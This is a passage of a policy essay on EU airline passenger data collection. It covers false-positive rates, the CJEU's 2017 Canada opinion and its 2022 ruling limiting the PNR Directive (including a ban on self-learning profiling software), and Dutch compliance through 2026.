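The Commission's 2020 review contains the first EU-wide figures. In 2019, automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers. After checking the matches, the passenger information units sent data on 0.11% of passengers to the police or other authorities, so they discarded 81% of the matches. In 2018, the system flagged 0.25% of passengers and staff confirmed 0.04%, so they discarded 84%. The CJEU summarised this as at least five wrong matches out of six (83%) in both years, which is about right for 2018 and slightly too high for 2019.

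The Commission thought these numbers showed that the system was well targeted, since almost all passengers passed through without anyone examining their data. That is fair as far as the ordinary traveller is concerned, but 0.11% of every 100 million passengers is still 110,000 people whose names go to the authorities. Even a match that staff have confirmed is only a reason to look further, so many of these people may be innocent too. The percentages also combine database matches with matches to risk rules, so they cannot be used to judge how well the rules work.

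We should expect a high share of false positives when the people sought are rare. Suppose that 100 million people fly and 10,000 of them are carrying drugs. A very good rule might catch 90% of the couriers and wrongly flag only one innocent passenger in 1,000. It would flag 9,000 couriers and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged passenger in twelve would be a courier. If the targets were instead 100 terrorists, an equally accurate rule would flag 90 of them and the same 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged passenger in 1,100 would be a terrorist. Halving the false positive rate would improve this to about one in 550.

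This arithmetic supports in 't Veld's insistence on judging the system separately for each purpose. But false positives alone do not prove that a system is useless. The CJEU held that they made the system less suitable but not unsuitable, provided that staff check the matches properly.

More recent German figures show what happens after that check. According to Statewatch, the federal criminal police received 548 million passenger records in 2024, which led to 1,525 arrests. More than 67,000 people were flagged and searched without the police taking further action, about 44 for each arrest. Some of these searches may have had other useful results, and many of the arrests may have come from lists of wanted people. Still, officers stopped all of these travellers despite the human review.

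The best evidence against in 't Veld comes from individual cases that member states gave the European Commission. In one, a risk rule based on earlier arrests picked out a passenger unknown to the police who was carrying four kilograms of heroin. In another, two men arrested while exchanging drugs and money denied knowing each other, but old booking records showed that they had flown together 20 times in two years. In 't Veld had told the Lords that there was "just no need" for a massive database of everyone's data. The search in the second case was the targeted kind she accepted, but it depended on such a database.

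These cases show that the data can be useful, but the authorities selected the cases, which do not show how often the system succeeds. The Commission conceded that it may be difficult to isolate the exact effect of booking data in a given case, much as Dodd had said twelve years earlier. One reason is that in some countries the police seldom tell the passenger information unit what became of the people whose names it sent them. The national authorities also could not say whether databases, watch lists or risk rules were the most useful. The Commission nevertheless concluded that the collection was necessary, largely because those authorities said they could not have achieved the same results without it.

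By 2020, officials could partly answer in 't Veld's question about false positives, but they had published no EU-wide count of arrests or prevented attacks. The Commission has since begun another evaluation of the Directive. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) addressed the necessity question without better figures, limiting the Directive's powers to what was "strictly necessary".

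## What the EU Court of Justice decided in 2022 and how it bears on her arguments

In 't Veld warned in 2010 that a court might rule against the passenger data agreements that politicians approved. Four years later she helped bring a new agreement with Canada before the EU Court of Justice. The Court's opinion on that agreement became the model for its 2022 ruling on the PNR Directive.

### The Canadian precedent

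The EU and Canada signed their agreement in June 2014, but it could not take effect without the Parliament's consent. In 't Veld was again the rapporteur. That November, in *Motion for a resolution*, in 't Veld, Griesbeck and Wikström (2014) proposed on behalf of the liberal group that the Parliament ask for the Court's opinion before voting. They thought it uncertain whether the agreement respected the Charter, and noted that in April the Court had annulled the EU's directive on storing telephone and internet records. They also questioned the legal basis, because the Council relied on the treaty articles about police and judicial cooperation instead of the one about data protection.

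The Parliament accepted the proposal by 383 votes to 271, with 47 abstentions. This was the first time it had asked the Court to check a PNR agreement in advance, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs refer EU-Canada air passenger data deal to the EU Court* (2014). In 't Veld wanted the opinion to serve as a benchmark, since Russia, Mexico and other countries with weaker privacy rules were collecting flight data and might soon ask for their own agreements.

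The Court answered on 26 July 2017 that the EU could not conclude the agreement in its current form. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union* (2017) explains why. Canada would have received sensitive data, such as information about religion or health, without a solid enough justification, and could have kept all passengers' records after they left the country. The Court wanted a court or an independent body to approve most uses of the data during a passenger's stay, and it wanted the EU to base the agreement on both the police and the data protection articles. But it accepted the transfer and automated analysis of every passenger's data before arrival, which in 't Veld had resisted for years.

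Both sides welcomed the result. In L24.lt's *Rapporteur welcomes Court's rejection of EU-Canada passenger data deal* (2017), in 't Veld acknowledged that the Court had not rejected the use of personal data "as such". She added that the authorities could not access the data without a judge's permission and had to delete them once the passenger had left, which slightly overstated the limits. Screening before arrival needed no permission, and Canada could keep records for five years if the passenger seemed to pose a risk. The European People's Party, the Parliament's main centre-right group, took the opinion as support in principle for exchanging the data, according to Agence Europe's *EPP argues that Court has approved principle of PNR agreement with Canada*.

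The centre-right group was correct about the principle, but In 't Veld correctly predicted that the PNR Directive could face a challenge. A Belgian association filed one that same month.

### How the Directive survived

The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law of 25 December 2016, which put the PNR Directive into effect there. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), the league objected to the breadth of the data and to their collection from everyone. The Belgian law also covered trains, buses and ships within the EU, and the league argued that this indirectly brought back border controls. In October 2019 the Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice.

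On 21 June 2022, the CJEU upheld the Directive by relying on a general rule that if the wording of an EU law allows several readings, courts should prefer one that respects fundamental rights. It then read the Directive narrowly wherever the text was too loose. One legal commentary on the judgment is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

The Court narrowed the list of data fields. It found the heading "general remarks" too vague to be lawful on its own, so it limited the heading to the details given in brackets after it, all of which concern children travelling alone. It also limited payment information to the payment for the ticket, and contact details to those of the passenger, excluding anyone else who made the booking.

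The Court ruled against in 't Veld's main demand, holding that member states may collect and screen the data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. It repeated its 2017 reasoning that exempting some passengers would defeat the search for unknown suspects and let criminals avoid the check. That reasoning rests on the nature of the threat, and the Court did not ask for the record of results that in 't Veld had wanted since 2008. It was satisfied that the system could work at all because automated processing had already identified some passengers who posed a risk.

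That is a low standard of proof. In 't Veld had also asked whether something less intrusive, such as passport data, would be enough. The Court did not discuss that alternative, though its concern with unknown suspects implies that passport data would not be enough.

Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), EDRi regretted that the Directive had survived, while Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, presented the judgment in *Court ruling on passenger data* as protection against general suspicion. No public comment by in 't Veld on the ruling has been found.

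### Storage, access and flights within the EU

The Court came much closer to her position on how long data may be kept after the flight. It accepted that everyone's records could be stored for the first six months, because passenger information units need time to search for people whom nobody suspected. After that, it saw no connection between fighting crime and the records of passengers who had raised no suspicion. A unit may keep a record for the Directive's full five years only if there is objective evidence that the passenger may pose a risk, such as a match that staff have checked and confirmed.

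The six-month limit protects most travellers, but it can also deprive investigators of evidence. If neither of the two men in the Commission's drug case had attracted suspicion before, the limit would have erased most of the booking records that linked them.

The Court also restricted searches of stored data. The police must have new grounds for a request, and in cases of serious crime those grounds must support a reasonable suspicion that the person is involved. For terrorism, they need only objective material suggesting that the data could help in the particular case. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority must approve the search first. The passenger information unit cannot give this approval, because it is too close to the police who make the requests. The searches these rules allow closely resemble the targeted searches that in 't Veld had accepted in 2008.

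The ruling partly addressed her complaint about arrests of petty smugglers. The Court noted that some ordinary offences can reach the Directive's three-year sentence threshold under national law, and told member states to exclude them. It also barred units from using booking data against offences with no objective link to air travel.

The link may be indirect, however. It is enough that someone flew to prepare the crime or to escape afterwards, which could be true of much organised crime. The Court was stricter about other purposes. Belgium had included monitoring by its intelligence services among the permitted uses, but the Court held that national law may not add to the purposes in the Directive. It also ruled out using the data to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration.

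For flights within the EU, the Court required something like the targeted collection that in 't Veld's group had failed to obtain in 2016. A member state may collect data on all such flights only if it faces a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The measure must have a time limit, which the state may extend if the threat continues, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it. Without such a threat, the state must limit collection to particular routes, travel patterns or airports for which it has specific indications, and review that choice regularly. The same conditions apply to trains, buses and ships. The time limit somewhat resembles the sunset clause that in 't Veld supported in 2010.

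### Profiling under conditions

The Court allowed units to compare every passenger with pre-determined criteria, but attached conditions to each step of the process. It did not adopt the total ban on profiling that the Parliament had demanded in 2010.

The Court first limited the databases that units may search. The Directive refers to "relevant databases", which could include the files of intelligence agencies or even private companies. The Court feared that units could combine these files with booking data to build a detailed profile of someone merely because they planned to fly. It therefore allowed units to search only databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert, and only for the crimes the Directive covers.

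The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and they must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against. Under the invented cocaine rule described earlier, the unit might now have to subtract points for something that makes smuggling less likely, such as a long history of similar trips, if it lawfully holds that information. But the unit cannot give credit for a fact that is missing from its data, so the woman flying to her father's funeral might still be a match.

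Units must also review their criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives. In 't Veld had asked for something similar when she demanded figures on wrong matches, although the Court did not require the units to publish any.

On discrimination, the Court went beyond the Directive's list of forbidden criteria. It held that even a neutrally worded rule is unlawful if it particularly disadvantages people of, for example, a certain religion or ethnic origin. In principle, this addresses proxies. A rule about cash payments on one route could now be unlawful because of whom it selects. The ruling did not add nationality to the list, but a rule based on nationality could fail the same test if it mostly affected one ethnic group.

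The scheme depends heavily on human review. After an automated match, the unit may not pass a passenger's data to the police unless its staff find grounds for a reasonable suspicion. The staff need clear, objective standards for this decision and must keep records of it, so that supervisors can check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the computer disagree, the police should prefer the reviewer's result. These rules are demanding because reviewers often have only a booking to look at. A unit that follows them strictly should discard many matches that it would previously have sent to the airport.

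Finally, the traveller must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the traveller sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the software, and so must the traveller unless this would threaten state security. Under the Court's rules, a traveller whom European officers kept stopping would have a much better claim to an explanation than in 't Veld had in America. But somebody who loses twenty minutes to a bag search will seldom find it worth suing, so the right will mostly help people who suffer something more serious.

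### Self-learning systems

In paragraph 194 of the judgment, the CJEU also held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out artificial intelligence in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". It mentioned in particular changes to the criteria and their weighting.

The Court also reasoned that such software could make the required human checks pointless. It could also be so opaque that nobody could tell why it had picked someone out, which would make it very hard for that person to challenge the result or prove discrimination.

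The Court plainly forbids software that keeps adjusting its own criteria. For example, a program could not raise the cocaine rule's score for paying in cash from 30 points to 45 after a week of successful searches, without anyone approving the change. A program might instead search old records and report that couriers tend to book late and pay in cash, after which an analyst checks the pattern and writes a fixed rule. The wording of paragraph 194 does not seem to forbid this, because a person has decided on the criteria before any passenger is assessed.

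It is less clear how the Court would treat a model that staff train on old records, test, approve and then leave unchanged. The model no longer learns, but it may have thousands of weights, and staff may be unable to explain why it scored one booking higher than another.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ban reaches, partly because of the sentence's grammar. The words about changing without human review may describe machine learning in general, which would mean the Court excluded all of it, or they may specify the type it excluded, which would leave other types possible. Breyer read the ruling as a ban on "black box" machine learning for scoring passengers. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), called the passage "rather ambiguous" and thought that it allowed machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. Another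 contribution to the same Verfassungsblog series (2023) called the ban's exact scope debatable but considered it clear that the Court insisted on meaningful human involvement.

The narrower reading fits the words better, since the Court would have had little reason to mention human review if it made no difference. But the Court's concern about opacity applies equally to a model that has stopped learning. A judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program uses them, which would be difficult if the unit cannot explain a score. So the dispute matters most for software that suggests rules to an analyst, and less for models that nobody can interpret.

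Gerards also doubted that human review, on which the Court relied heavily, prevents discrimination. People stereotype too, and it is far from obvious that their profiles would produce fewer errors than an algorithm's. In 't Veld had also doubted officers' instincts. Gerards put more trust in the Court's procedural rules about records, clear review standards and access for judges, and would have liked the Court to require safeguards against discrimination in how algorithms are programmed and trained.

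### The Dutch response

The ruling left the Belgian Constitutional Court to decide the league's case, but did not allow it to keep unlawful parts of the Belgian law in force for a transitional period. In the 2023–24 session, seven members of the Belgian parliament, including Verherstraeten and Rigot, introduced a bill to amend the law, *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 25 december 2016*.

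The Netherlands, In 't Veld's own country, was slow to comply. Nine days after the judgment, the Dutch justice minister told parliament that she wanted to work out the consequences with other member states. Until then, she wrote, changing how the Dutch passenger information unit worked would not be responsible or appropriate (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*).

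The Dutch data protection authority rejected this in February 2023. In the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Oproep tot analyse en aanpassen PNR-wetgeving en PNR-verwerkingen* (2023), it told the minister that the ruling applied immediately and that she could not wait for a common European line. It said that the unit was unlawfully processing booking data on a large scale, and gave her two weeks to reply. It also noted that Dutch law let access to older records be approved by a public prosecutor, who is not an independent judicial authority. DutchNews.nl's *Stop collecting airline passenger details in a database* (2023) reported that the government had to stop processing all passengers' details. The authority had demanded an end only to processing that broke the ruling, though it did not rule out imposing a ban.

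The government then chose a general storage period of three years. In a May 2023 letter, the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) described this as in line with "an interpretation" of the judgment. It is hard to see how the judgment supports this, because the Court objected to keeping the records of all unsuspected passengers beyond six months, and a three-year period still allows that, though for less time than before.

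The three-year period still applied in March 2026. By then the new minister, David van Weel, had started work on a law to bring the Dutch rules into line with the judgment. In *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), he agreed with the unit's data protection officer that three years was appropriate and that the Netherlands should wait for the results of the Commission's evaluation of the Directive.

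After the ruling, the Netherlands had begun to select flights within the EU rather than process them all. On 24 June 2026 Van Weel suspended the selection. He announced in a second letter, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), that the unit would temporarily process and store passenger data from every flight within the EU. The public prosecution service had advised him that the country faced a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, which was the Court's condition for covering all such flights.

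The Court allows such a measure, so the decision may well be lawful. But the Court also requires that a court or an independent body be able to review whether the threat exists, and Van Weel did not say who would do this. He plans to decide in 2027, after new advice from the prosecutors, whether to extend the suspension or return to selected flights.
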